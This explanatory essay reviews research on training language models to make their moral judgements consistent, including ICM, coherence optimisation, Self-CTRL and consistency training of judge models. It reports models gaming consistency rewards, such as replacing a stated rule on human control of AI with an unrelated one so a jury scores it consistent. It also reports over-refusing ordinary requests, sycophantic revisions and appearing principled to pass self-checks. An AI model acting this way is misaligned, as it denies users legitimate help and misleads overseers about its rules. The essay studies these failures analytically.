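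Suppose three authors rank three tennis players from tallest to shortest. The first ranks them Ann, Ben, Cem; the second Ben, Cem, Ann; and the third Cem, Ann, Ben. Each ranking is consistent, but two authors say that Ann is taller than Ben, two that Ben is taller than Cem, and two that Cem is taller than Ann. A model that believes each claim in proportion to how many authors assert it will believe all three, even though they cannot all be true. This is called a discursive dilemma.

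Betz and Richardson simulated 120 groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors, who wrote in an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, such as "taller" and "shorter". They trained a new model on each group's texts. When most of the authors had expressed a view on a sentence, the model's confidence in it was close to the share of votes in its favour. Some models violated up to one in five of the constraints that rule out circular orderings, such as A being taller than B, B taller than C, and C taller than A.

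Moral writing could have the same effect, since people who disagree about doctors and lawyers may each be consistent. Betz and Richardson mention Delphi, an early model built to make moral judgements. It said that it would be wrong to hurt a cat so that a dog could survive, wrong to hurt the dog so that the cat could survive, and wrong to let both die. (These verdicts conflict only if at least one option must be permissible, which philosophers who believe in genuine moral dilemmas deny.)

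They then had each model train on its own writing. Each of the 600 rounds had four steps:

1. A program picks 200 sentences that the model strongly believes and uses them as prompts.
2. The model writes five continuations of each. The simulated authors wrote in arguments, with conclusions that followed from earlier sentences, so the model tends to do the same.
3. The program keeps well-formed sentences from the texts that the model rates as most probable, roughly the top 15%.
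4. It hides the word for "taller" or "shorter" in each sentence and trains the model to fill it in.

One set of models was trained on texts by groups of 15 authors who disagreed widely and stated only some of their beliefs. In these models, the share of violated constraints fell from about 15% to under 4%. Further training on the authors' own texts brought no comparable improvement. The models' beliefs also changed less and less over the rounds, as expected if they were approaching an equilibrium.

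In this procedure, the model starts from a strongly held belief, writes down what follows, and sometimes arrives at a sentence to which it had assigned a low probability. Training on that sentence makes it more probable. No step looks for conflicts or penalises them. Again, a weakly held belief changes, but this time because of an argument from stronger beliefs, which is closer to how Rawls and Goodman imagined revision than reducing the gap between two numbers.

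The artificial language makes this easier than it would be in ethics. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cem, then Ann must be taller than Cem, but a verdict on doctors doesn't strictly imply anything about lawyers. The simulated authors also disagreed about heights that had no true values, so the experiment can't show whether the models' beliefs became more accurate.

ContraSolver, a 2024 algorithm, removes preference cycles more directly. A model compares pairs of responses to the same prompt, and each comparison becomes an arrow labelled with the model's confidence. ContraSolver first connects the responses using the highest-confidence arrows that don't form a cycle. It then checks the remaining arrows, resolves contradictions by giving up low-confidence preferences, and uses the resulting preferences for training.

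The same steps would work on moral comparisons. Suppose a model judges that lying to a client is worse than lying to a patient (confidence 0.9), that lying to a patient is worse than lying to a friend (0.8), and that lying to a friend is worse than lying to a client (0.6). The algorithm would keep the first two comparisons and give up the third. But perhaps the low confidence in the third reflects a real consideration, such as the trust between friends, that is missing from the other two comparisons.

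### Internal Coherence Maximization

In the methods described so far, the model's confidence in a judgement largely determines whether that judgement is kept. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) gives more influence to the other judgements in the set. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents ICM as a method for pretrained models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training. ICM labels a collection of claims true or false without any human labels, then trains the model on the labels it produced.

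Each labelled set *D* receives a score,

*U*(*D*) = *α* · *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

The term *P*(*D*) measures mutual predictability. For each claim, the program shows the model all the other claims with their labels and records the log probability the model gives to this claim's label. *P*(*D*) is the sum of these log probabilities. *I*(*D*) counts the pairs of labels that break a simple rule, for example by marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

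Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on the tests that check a program is more harmless than writing correct code, and correct code is more harmless than cheating. The rule allows only one claim in each opposing pair to be true. This narrows the options, but labels that favour lying and cheating still satisfy the rule, as do labels that favour honesty and correct code. The labels favouring honesty and correct code score higher because of what the pretrained model has already learned about harmlessness.

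Trying every possible labelling would take too long, so ICM builds up a set gradually:

1. Start with about eight claims, label them at random, and repair any conflicts.
2. Pick another claim, with a strong preference for unlabelled ones that are logically related to claims in the set. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others. The program may also return to a claim it has already labelled.
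3. If the new label conflicts with an old one, list every consistent way of labelling the two claims and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If the score changes by a negative amount Δ, keep the change anyway with probability e^(Δ/*T*), where *T* gets smaller during the search.

Accepting some changes that lower the score early on helps the search escape a poor start. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 1% chance at the two-thousandth. Accuracy on one dataset fell only moderately even when all the starting labels were wrong. People's revised judgements about trolley problems seem to depend more on their starting point, although those people were answering a few questions in order and couldn't search through thousands of alternatives.

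Step 3 is needed because the penalty for conflicts is tiny. Wen and colleagues usually began with *α* = 50, so breaking one rule lowers the score no more than reducing the probability of a single label from 0.90 to 0.88. They found that maximising the score alone left many conflicts in place.

This step also determines which judgement gives way. Suppose the set already contains verdicts against lying by accountants, nurses and financial advisers. After seeing them, the model might give "permissible" a probability of 0.4 for the doctor's lie and 0.1 for the lawyer's. Labelling both lies permissible adds ln 0.4 + ln 0.1 = −3.2 to *P*(*D*), and labelling both impermissible adds ln 0.6 + ln 0.9 = −0.6, so ICM forbids both if we ignore the effect on the other labels. The doctor judgement gives way, although the model would permit that lie nine times in ten if asked about it alone.

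A large number of related judgements can therefore outweigh a confident one, much as a person might abandon a firm view after noticing how badly it fits with everything else they believe. The outcome depends on which cases the compiler of the collection chose. If the collection had contained mostly white lies between friends, the same search might have labelled both lies permissible.

ICM's labels are single words, "True" or "False", with no reasoning before them, so both the search and any training on the labels work on direct answers.

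### How much of the gain comes from consistency?

On standard tests, models trained on ICM's labels scored 77.0% at judging solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% for models trained on correct labels. On a test of common misconceptions, they scored 90.9%, compared with 92.0%. At judging which of two responses is more helpful and harmless, they scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on labels from individual people. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant's average score matched that of one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's human labels.

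Without the consistency rule, the search nearly always collapsed into giving every claim the same label on the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks, because identical labels are easy to predict from one another. On misconceptions, removing the rule did only moderate harm. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's success and that the rule mainly prevents collapse. They add that predictability probably enforces subtler kinds of consistency that no simple rule captures. That seems right, and it matters for moral questions because most conflicts there are of the subtler kind.

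Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested simpler methods on the same datasets and came to a less favourable view. Showing a pretrained model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between its performance with no examples and with many correctly labelled ones. Random labels don't indicate which claims are true, so much of the apparent gain must come from showing the model what kind of task it faces. A method that fed the model's own predictions back as examples, and made them obey the consistency rule, closed 83% to 100% of the gap. These predictions depend on each other, so mutual predictability may still have helped indirectly.

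They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and the same settings, label accuracy for helpfulness and harmlessness rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256 claims. They report that the consistency rule for the misconceptions test used the answer key, because it required two answers to share a label whenever both were correct or both incorrect. If the model recognised one answer as false, the rule could settle others the model was unsure about. This inflates the result, and no developer could use such a rule on moral questions without already knowing the answers.

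The advantage over human labels may also be limited to small datasets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, the accuracy of models trained on correct labels rose by about ten percentage points. The simpler unsupervised methods improved less or not at all, and some collapsed. They did not test ICM at that size. Their explanation is that a large labelled dataset teaches a model something new, whereas a method that uses only the model's own judgements can at best bring out what the model has already learned.

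Wen and colleagues demonstrated that limit. They invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and used ICM to label which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. A moral view that is rare or absent in the pretraining text should be just as hard to elicit with ICM, however consistent the view is.

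### ICM on moral judgements

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to moral questions with four open-weight models. One of their datasets, ETHICS, contains short cases such as "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat", followed by the claim that the act was clearly wrong. The table compares how often the pretrained models' answers, when given no examples, and ICM's labels matched the expected answer.

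| Type of case | Model | No examples | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense | Mistral-7B | 67% | 96% |
| Utilitarian | Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarian | Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 82% |
| Utilitarian | Mistral-7B | 49% | 60% |

Accuracy here means agreement with labels from crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Britain. ETHICS uses labels checked by several raters and leaves out ambiguous cases. A score of 86% therefore shows that the model's labels mostly match a broad consensus on easy cases. It doesn't show how ICM would treat a question like the doctor's lie, which such a dataset would probably exclude.

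Part of the improvement may come from making the task clear. The starting scores come from pretrained models that had seen no examples, and Shrivastava and colleagues found that even random labels help such models a great deal. But this probably doesn't explain all of it, because ICM also beat chat models that had seen many examples with human labels. Only models trained on human labels did better on ETHICS, and models trained on ICM's labels matched them on most tasks.

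The explicit consistency rule may also have contributed little. Alizadeh and colleagues illustrate it with "A better than B" and "B better than A", which suits the utilitarian cases, where the model compares two outcomes. A single story about a dog and some expired meat has no such opposite. Their other main dataset, Norm Bank, does include logically paired statements, but they used a random sample of 2,024 items from about 1.7 million. If they drew the statements individually, the sample would contain only a handful of complete pairs, and the gains would have come almost entirely from mutual predictability. The utilitarian cases, where the rule clearly applies, improved least.

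In a test of social bias, the models judged statements that apply 38 human rights to 213 groups of people, such as whether poor people have the right to own property. The pretrained models gave the wrong answer in 12.0% of cases, the chat models in 9.9%, and ICM in 4.1%. Of the three tests, this one comes closest to measuring whether a model treats like cases alike. But it is unusually favourable to ICM, because the expected answer about a given right is the same for every group, so any method that makes the labels more uniform should reduce the errors. The test includes no group for which a different answer would be correct, so it can't show whether the method also erases distinctions that should stay.

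A set of labels can be coherent without representing everyone's values. *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment*, a thesis at George Washington University, uses ICM to construct examples of how particular groups apply their values to survey questions. If ICM can produce a coherent set of labels for each of two groups that disagree, coherence alone doesn't determine which set a model should learn.

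### Coherence as a preference for short descriptions

It is puzzling that a model can become more accurate by training on its own answers. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain this by connecting coherence with compression. They consider a policy, which is a complete set of answers with one answer *a* for each question, and define its coherence as

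*χ* = log₂ P(*a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₃ | *a*₁, *a*₂) + …

Each term uses the probability that a reference model, usually a pretrained one, gives to an answer after seeing the earlier ones. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set of answers, and −*χ* is roughly the number of bits an efficient code would need to record them. A policy that follows a pattern takes fewer bits than one full of unexplained exceptions, because its early answers make the later ones predictable.

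A policy can be coherent in this sense and still give the doctor and the lawyer different verdicts. For example, a policy that permits comforting lies only when the listener has nothing left to decide follows a pattern, so it could have a short description if the reference model represents that distinction. The squared penalty would remove the distinction, while a preference for short descriptions could keep it.

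Maximising coherence can overturn every answer the model would have given separately. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more popular than mayonnaise, at 35%, but only 17.5% of people choose both. The most coherent policy is therefore mayonnaise on both, with *χ* = −1.74 against −2.51 for mustard and ketchup, although mayonnaise is not the favourite for either dish.

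Short descriptions help because they leave less room for fitting the known answers by luck. Suppose we know the right answers to *N* randomly chosen questions. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, a policy's accuracy on all the questions differs from its accuracy on those *N* by at most

√( (−2*χ* + log₂ e + log₂(1/*δ*)) / (2*N*) ).

With *N* = 1,000 and *δ* = 0.05, the limit is about 15 percentage points for a policy that takes 20 bits to describe and 32 points for one that takes 100 bits. If two policies fit the known answers equally well, the one with the shorter description has the better guarantee.

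The guarantee depends on the reference model, because a policy that is short for one model can be long for another. Qiu and colleagues prove that the best guarantee of this type comes from the reference model closest to the process that produces the right answers, and they argue that a pretrained language model is the closest one available. The guarantee is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and they note that the method with the best lower bound need not be the best in practice. Their explanation of why coherence also works without any known answers is a conjecture supported by an informal argument. ICM is similar to the method they analyse, but it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

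A pretrained model probably already approximates the truth in mathematics, because most published solutions are correct. Its value judgements, however, approximate what people write about right and wrong. Optimising them for coherence should therefore produce a more consistent version of common moral opinion, which may or may not be an improvement.

A chat model may be a worse reference than a pretrained one. Qiu and colleagues measured how well coherence tracked the public ratings of eight language models. As the reference model grew, the match improved most for pretrained models and least for chat models. Eight models is a small sample, and the ratings reflect what users like as well as what is true. If the result holds, a developer who wants to revise a chat model's judgements might do better to compute coherence with the pretrained model it came from.

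Pushing coherence too far can also make answers worse. In one experiment, a model with a billion weights repeatedly revised its answers to 100 mathematics problems based on its other answers. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, but accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%. Some of that difference is luck, since picking the best of 40 noisy results favours lucky rounds. Qiu and colleagues also saw some runs settle on answers that were highly coherent but often wrong. They recommend stopping when accuracy starts to fall, which requires an answer key. For a moral question, a developer would first have to decide whose answers to count as correct.

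## Does consistency training change the answers a model gives without reasoning?

Consistency training can change the answers a model gives without reasoning, but the evidence comes from related behaviours, such as whether a model refuses a request. There appears to be no published study in which a model is trained only on the feedback that two of its moral judgements conflict, and then tested on its direct answers.

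The missing experiment would start by collecting a model's direct answers to several hundred pairs of moral questions and asking people which pairs of answers conflict. Training would then reward one copy of the model for removing each conflict, whichever judgement it gave up. A second copy would get the same reward for making its answers match in pairs that people had judged compatible. Afterwards, both copies would answer new and old questions twice, once with only yes or no and once after a chain of thought.

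The closest evidence comes from Alizadeh and colleagues, who trained pretrained models on moral labels chosen by Internal Coherence Maximization. The models apparently answered "True" or "False" directly when tested. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements, Llama-3.1-8B began only slightly above chance. The labels chosen for it were at least 81% accurate, and training on them brought the model's accuracy slightly above that. At least about a quarter of its direct answers must therefore have changed.

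A model that scores near chance may have misunderstood the prompt rather than held the opposite view. The search also gave the model a label for every claim, which is far more information than being told that two labels conflict. The result shows that training on coherent labels can change a model's direct answers, but not whether reporting a conflict alone could change a judgement the model already holds.

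### Changing the rule or changing the behaviour

A model may say that it never assists with discrimination and then help a university look for minority applicants who lack "cultural fit". In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) turned such conflicts into a training signal, using the joint objective from Pres's earlier position paper. They asked the model how it handles a category of request and, in a separate prompt, gave it a request from that category. Neither prompt included the other or the model's response to it.

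Let *r* be the rule the model states in reply to a question *q*, let *y* be its reply to a request *x*, and let *φ* be a score for how well the rule and the reply agree. Training lowers

*L* = −E[ *φ* · ( *λ* log *p*(*y* | *x*) + (1 − *λ*) log *p*(*r* | *q*) ) ],

where E is the average over sampled rules and replies. With *λ* = 1, training changes only the behaviour, and replies that fit the stated rule become more probable. With *λ* = 0, it changes only the rule, and rules that fit the behaviour become more probable. With *λ* = 0.5, both can move.

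A test with imaginary coins gives the cleanest result, because a program can check whether the chance of heads a model states matches the flips it generates. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B to write out flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads. For half of the coins, they also taught it to state that chance. For the other half, the model could produce flips but could not state the chance. They then rewarded it, on 40 of the coins in the second half, for stating a chance that predicted its own flips. The model stated the chance inside a one-line program, without reasoning first.

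*R*² measures how well the stated chances match the true ones. It is 1 if every stated chance is exact and 0 if the model does no better than stating the average for every coin. On ten coins that the consistency training never used, *R*² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained on the true chances of the other 90 coins reached 0.62. Consistency training therefore improved the model's direct statements about as much as training on the right answers did. This worked because the model's flips were already roughly right, so bringing the statements into line with them made the statements more accurate. In the case of the doctor and the lawyer, we can't assume that either judgement is roughly right.

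### What happened to refusals

The second test used requests that raise questions of safety, privacy or discrimination. The prompts contained no instruction to reason, and replies were capped at 150 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, during training. The replies therefore appear to be answers given without reasoning, though they are full replies rather than one-word verdicts.

No program can check whether a reply follows a rule stated in ordinary language, so eight copies of the original model acted as a jury. Four had instructions to favour a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and four to reject one. The jury was meant to split over a vague rule such as "be safe" but agree on a precise one. An extra reward discouraged refusals that the stated rule did not call for, because a model that says it refuses everything and does so is perfectly consistent.

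The first row of the table gives the share of harmful requests on a standard safety test that got a harmful answer. The second row gives the share of requests the model refused from a set that it ought to refuse under its rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote this set after reading the rule.

| | Before training | Only the rule changes | Both change | Only the behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 15% | somewhat below 15% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
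| Refusals that matched the rule | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| Ordinary requests refused | 1% or 3% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

(The paper gives two different starting figures for ordinary requests.)

Behaviour training clearly changed what the model did without reasoning, and some of the change was unwelcome. Refusals of ordinary requests rose at least threefold, though Pres and colleagues call the rise small. The trained model also refused to suggest sharp comebacks for a bullied character in a story, which is a reasonable request from a writer.

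It is less clear that agreement with the rule caused the change. The researchers trained another copy by asking it only whether it would endorse each reply, without showing it a rule. That copy was slightly better than the behaviour-trained copy at refusing what its rule said it would refuse. Gemini could also predict this copy's behaviour without reading any rule 81.5% of the time, compared with 78.5% for the behaviour-trained copy and 73% for the model before training. Both methods seem to have made the model more cautious, as anyone would expect a chatbot to be. Pres and colleagues similarly suggest that the untrained rules were vague and that the easiest way to satisfy a vague rule is to be generally careful.

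In their figures, reading the model's rule lowered Gemini's accuracy from 78.5% to about 72% after behaviour training, but raised it from 73% to about 95% after training on the rule alone. Training on the rule alone therefore made the model describe itself much better but barely changed its conduct.

The model reached this result in a troubling way. One request was for a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects come first. Before training on the rule, the model wrote the policy even though its stated rule set limits in that area, and the jury scored the pair at 0. After training, the model still wrote the policy, but its rule for questions about human control over AI instead prohibited instructions for hacking credit card systems, descriptions of suicide methods, and instructions for physical harm. The jury scored this pair at 1.

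The jurors had instructions to answer "no" whenever a rule concerned a different topic from the request, so they should have rejected it. A larger model might have made a better jury, as Pres and colleagues suggest, but training would still favour weaker rules. A model that says professionals must not deceive people who rely on them, and then permits the doctor's lie, could become consistent without changing any of its verdicts by saying instead that doctors must not forge prescriptions.

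In early runs the model often reported "be safe" as its rule for every kind of request. The researchers had to demand specific criteria and group the requests into separate categories before it stated a rule that its answers could contradict. Another model, Qwen3-8B, complied with almost everything in the training set, so a precise rule about refusals and an empty one fitted its behaviour equally well. Its consistency score started high, which left little for training to improve. Training on moral questions should therefore use borderline cases, where a rule about deception has to permit some lies and forbid others.

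### Agreement by almost never saying no

A model can also earn a consistency reward by giving nearly the same verdict every time. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with models that judge whether another model's reply breaks a set of rules. These judges reasoned before giving their verdicts, so the study doesn't test answers given without reasoning.

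The researchers took 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. In one conversation, a parent asked about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old, and the AI replied that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that this reply broke the rule against regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57.

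If breaking one rule breaks the set, the verdict on the set should equal the strictest verdict on any single rule:

*Y*(set) = max( *Y*(rule 1), …, *Y*(rule 57) ),

with "yes, broken" counted as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. Across six judges and 500 conversations, this equation failed in roughly 10% to 30% of cases with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. The judges could add up perfectly well. When they had to write down a verdict on each rule before judging the set, the final verdict almost always matched their own list. The entries on the list had changed, because the judges usually treated a rule more leniently when other rules surrounded it. Forcing them to go through every rule reduced the inconsistency of three judges and increased that of two, so more orderly reasoning is not a dependable cure.

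Liao and colleagues then trained two models to make their verdict on the set consistent with their single-rule verdicts. They stored the single-rule verdicts beforehand, rewarded the model when its verdict on the set matched the strictest of them, and penalised it for changing its single-rule verdicts. The researchers say that changing the single-rule verdicts instead would have been equally valid.

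| | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on the full set that changed | 36.4% | 81.6% |
| Verdicts on single rules that changed | 3.7% | 10.3% |
| Verdicts on the full set after training | "yes", "unsure" and "no" all occur | rarely "no" |

Gemma's inconsistency rate on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Its reasoning about the full set also became more than a third longer and covered individual rules in more depth. Qwen became much more consistent too, but it now classified nearly every reply as breaking the rules.

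This is unsurprising. Suppose a judge checks each of the 57 rules separately and has an independent 5% chance of finding a violation of each. The chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.95^57, or about 95%. A program that always answered "yes" would then agree with the target about 95% of the time, so learning when to answer "no" could have improved Qwen's agreement only slightly.

Qwen may even have drawn the correct conclusion from its single-rule verdicts, if those verdicts nearly always included a violation. We could find out how much it learned by comparing it with the program that always prints "yes". The same comparison matters for any consistency training on moral questions, because a model can treat the doctor and the lawyer alike by forbidding every lie or by permitting every lie. Training discourages such blanket rules only if it includes enough pairs on which the verdicts should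 differ, such as the patient with nothing left to decide and the patient choosing between surgery and radiotherapy. Training on moral arguments carries a similar risk. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports that such training made verdicts steadier when the options swapped places, but not more valid.

The strictest single verdict is also a doubtful training target. The 57 rules include "Be creative" and "Be warm", and a judge given only "Be creative" may mark down a plain answer to a tax question. A judge given the other rules as well may accept the answer because the question called for accuracy. Training would remove this leniency even though it rests on a relevant difference. The judges were also lenient about preventing imminent harm, where this justification doesn't apply.

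Liao and colleagues also tried keeping the judge unchanged and having a program rewrite the rules. In one version, "Be creative" became a rule to be original "when the prompt calls for imagination or creativity". Two rewritten sets made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations newly consistent, while 4.0% became newly inconsistent. This is closer to what Rawls had in mind than the training was, because the rewrite revised the principle by adding the circumstances in which it applies.

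### Verdicts that come before the reasons

We might still learn something about direct verdicts from results about reasoned ones, if a model has often settled its verdict before it writes any reasons. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) looked for such early verdicts in five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. In one of its four tasks, Social Chemistry, the model judges whether an everyday action, such as "telling on people", is appropriate.

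Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". At the colon, before the model has written a word, its internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

*w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no).

They then scored each new question by how closely its list pointed in the direction *w*. On Social Chemistry, a question that a model would answer "yes" scored higher than one it would answer "no" in 99.3% to 99.8% of comparisons. On logic puzzles, the figure was only 69% to 88%, as we would expect if the models work out those answers while writing.

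The chains of thought helped little on the moral task. Four of the five models were slightly more accurate without one. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed at most 2% of the answers, while replacing it with similar reasoning for the opposite verdict changed between 10% and 38%. In a small informal test, Claude Haiku 4.5 also became less accurate on moral benchmarks as the prompts asked for more reasoning. But some of those prompts told the model to argue against its first thought, which could have caused the drop in accuracy.

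Being able to predict a verdict does not prove that the model has reached it. Most Social Chemistry questions are easy, such as whether "keeping things clean" is appropriate, so the direction *w* may partly record whether an action sounds pleasant. To test for a causal effect, Cox and colleagues added multiples of *w* to the model's internal state while it wrote. This changed its answers more often than an equally strong push in a random direction. One Qwen model had judged telling on people inappropriate. After a push towards "yes", it wrote that this is also known as whistleblowing and is commendable, and it approved.

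In that example, the model made its reasons fit a verdict. However, the researchers kept pushing along *w* until the end of the answer, so they may have changed the final word directly and not an earlier commitment. The pattern was much weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, which its developer had trained to reason at length. Its answers were harder to predict in advance on every task except one about anachronisms, and pushing along *w* barely changed them. The evidence that models reach a verdict before they reason is therefore good for small, older models on easy moral questions, but whether it holds for current reasoning models on hard dilemmas is unknown.

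When a model reaches its verdict before writing its reasons, training it to write better reasons may not change the verdict. A model told that its judgements about the doctor and the lawyer conflict could learn to write that clients have decisions to make and dying patients do not. It could write this every time and still permit the lie to a patient who is choosing a treatment, because the stated difference plays no part in its verdict. Written reasons can still affect answers, since opposing reasons changed up to 38% of them. But a developer who wants to change the judgement should train and test the verdict, both with and without reasons. People also sometimes become more consistent without acknowledging any conflict, so a verdict can change without a new argument.

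### Training a model to start from its revised answer

Distillation here means training a model to immediately give an answer that it previously reached only after feedback and reasoning. In the running example, it would work as follows.

1. Ask the model for direct answers about the doctor and the lawyer.
2. Tell it that the answers conflict, let it reason, and record its final verdicts.
3. Remove the feedback and the reasoning, and keep only each original question with its final verdict.
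4. Train the model to give that verdict as a direct answer to the question.

Let *f* be the feedback, *c* a chain of thought, and *p*₀ the model before training. The probability of reaching verdict *y* on question *x* after feedback and reasoning is

*q*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*₀(*c* | *x*, *f*) · *p*₀(*y* | *x*, *f*, *c*),

where the sum runs over all the chains of thought the model might write. Training then chooses new weights *θ* to minimise

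*L*(*θ*) = −Σ *q*(*y* | *x*) log *p*_*θ*(*y* | *x*),

summed over questions and verdicts. The loss is lowest when the direct answer has the same probabilities as the reasoned one. The new model sees only *x*, so it can't lower the loss by writing a better argument. It has to change what it answers straight away.

Distillation pushes hardest on the judgement that reasoning changed most, whereas the squared penalty mostly moves the less certain one. The gradient on the log-odds of "yes" is *p* − *q*, the direct probability minus the reasoned one. Suppose that the model, after reasoning, forbids both lies in 80% of runs and permits both in 20%. The gradient is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for the doctor and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for the lawyer, so the more confident judgement gets the stronger push because reasoning went against it.

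The difference is greatest for a judgement that earlier training has made extreme. If the lawyer's probability were 0.004 and the doctor's 0.9, the squared penalty would give a gradient of about −0.007 on the lawyer's log-odds. If reasoning had raised the lawyer's probability to 0.9, distillation would give −0.896, over a hundred times stronger. But someone first has to get the model to revise that judgement in conversation, and an extreme probability makes this difficult.

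As with the squared penalty, equal probabilities do not guarantee matching answers. In the example, every reasoned run ended with matching verdicts, but the distilled model learns the two probabilities separately, so its answers will still clash 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. If the reasoned runs had split evenly between permitting both lies and forbidding both, the answers would clash 50% of the time, only slightly less than the original 58%. A developer can avoid this by choosing one resolution for each conflict before training, perhaps the one that most runs reached. This makes the model consistent but hides how divided its reasoning was.

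Distillation copies bad revisions as accurately as good ones. If the model gave up its view of the doctor only to please the user, training would make that sycophantic answer its default. A developer could use the false claims of conflict described earlier to filter out such revisions before training.

None of the studies above tried distillation on moral conflicts, and two related results are discouraging. Liao and colleagues first trained judges to imitate examples of consistent reasoning, before turning to reinforcement learning, and the judges generalised poorly to new conversations. Those examples included the reasoning, so this was not distillation into direct answers. *Reflect* (2026) describes a system in which a model checks its reply against written principles, then criticises and revises it. The revised replies looked like good training data, but models trained on them sometimes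 did worse when used in the same system. One suggested explanation is that the models had learned to sound principled, for instance by naming the principles, which let flawed replies pass their own checks.

Another approach trains the reasoning rather than the first answer. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to write a draft, criticise it against whatever principles the user supplies, and revise it before giving a final answer. One reward compares the revision with the draft, and another checks that the draft has not become worse than the original model's replies. Neither reward requires the draft to improve. The method may suit a developer who expects the principles to change, but any success would be in answers given after a chain of thought. In a small informal experiment, training Phi-3-mini on dialogues that show a speaker checking and revising answers raised its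 consistency under pressure from 1.23 to 1.63 on a four-point scale. Training it on a fixed persona instead raised the score to 1.89.

A distilled model that answers only "yes" or "no" can't give principled-sounding reasons, but it can take other shortcuts. If it learns to answer "no" about the doctor and the lawyer, it may have learned that professionals must not deceive people who rely on them, or it may have learned only to answer "no" to any question containing the word "lie".

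## What would a revision need in order to carry over to new cases?

We can tell whether a model has learned a principle about professionals or just a reaction to the word "lie" only by testing it on cases outside its training. Training also changes the model's answers to those cases, because the same weights produce all its answers. A training step that changes the verdict on the doctor will usually change the verdict on a financial adviser too, and we can calculate roughly by how much.

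### How one training step reaches an untrained case

Let *z*ᵢ be the log-odds that the model permits the lie in trained case *i*, and let *g*ᵢ = ∂*L*/∂*z*ᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to those log-odds. Let ∇*z*ᵢ be a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast *z*ᵢ rises as that weight rises. A training step of size *η* changes the weights by

Δ*θ* = −*η* · Σ *g*ᵢ ∇*z*ᵢ,

where the sum runs over the trained cases. If the step is small, the log-odds of an untrained case change by the dot product of ∇*z*(new) and Δ*θ*, which is

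Δ*z*(new) ≈ −*η* · Σ *g*ᵢ *K*ᵢ, with *K*ᵢ = ∇*z*ᵢ · ∇*z*(new).

We compute the dot product by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. *K*ᵢ is the overlap between the trained case and the new one. It is positive if the weight changes that raise one case's log-odds also tend to raise the other's, and zero if the two answers depend on unrelated weights.

The squared penalty gave gradients of 0.09 for the doctor and −0.24 for the lawyer. If the adviser's case has an overlap of 0.5 with each, a step of size 1 changes its log-odds by

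−(0.09 × 0.5 − 0.24 × 0.5) = +0.075.

The doctor's case pulls the adviser's down by 0.045 and the lawyer's pulls it up by 0.12, so they partly cancel. If the model permitted the adviser's lie with probability 0.30 before the step, that probability is now 0.32. It rose because the model was less certain about the lawyer than about the doctor, not because anything about advisers came up in training.

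Other overlaps, also invented, give different results.

| New case | Overlap with the doctor | Overlap with the lawyer | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial adviser and worried saver | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.075 |
| Nurse and patient | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.009 |
| Accountant and client | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.189 |
| Friend planning a surprise party | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.030 |

Suppose the model permitted the nurse's lie more readily than the accountant's before the step. The step narrows that gap by 0.198, although neither case was in the training, because the nurse's case overlaps more with the doctor's and the accountant's more with the lawyer's. If every new case had the same overlap with both trained cases, all the new log-odds would move together and the gaps between them would not change. So for consistency to spread, a large overlap is not enough, and each new case must also overlap more with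 the trained case it corresponds to.

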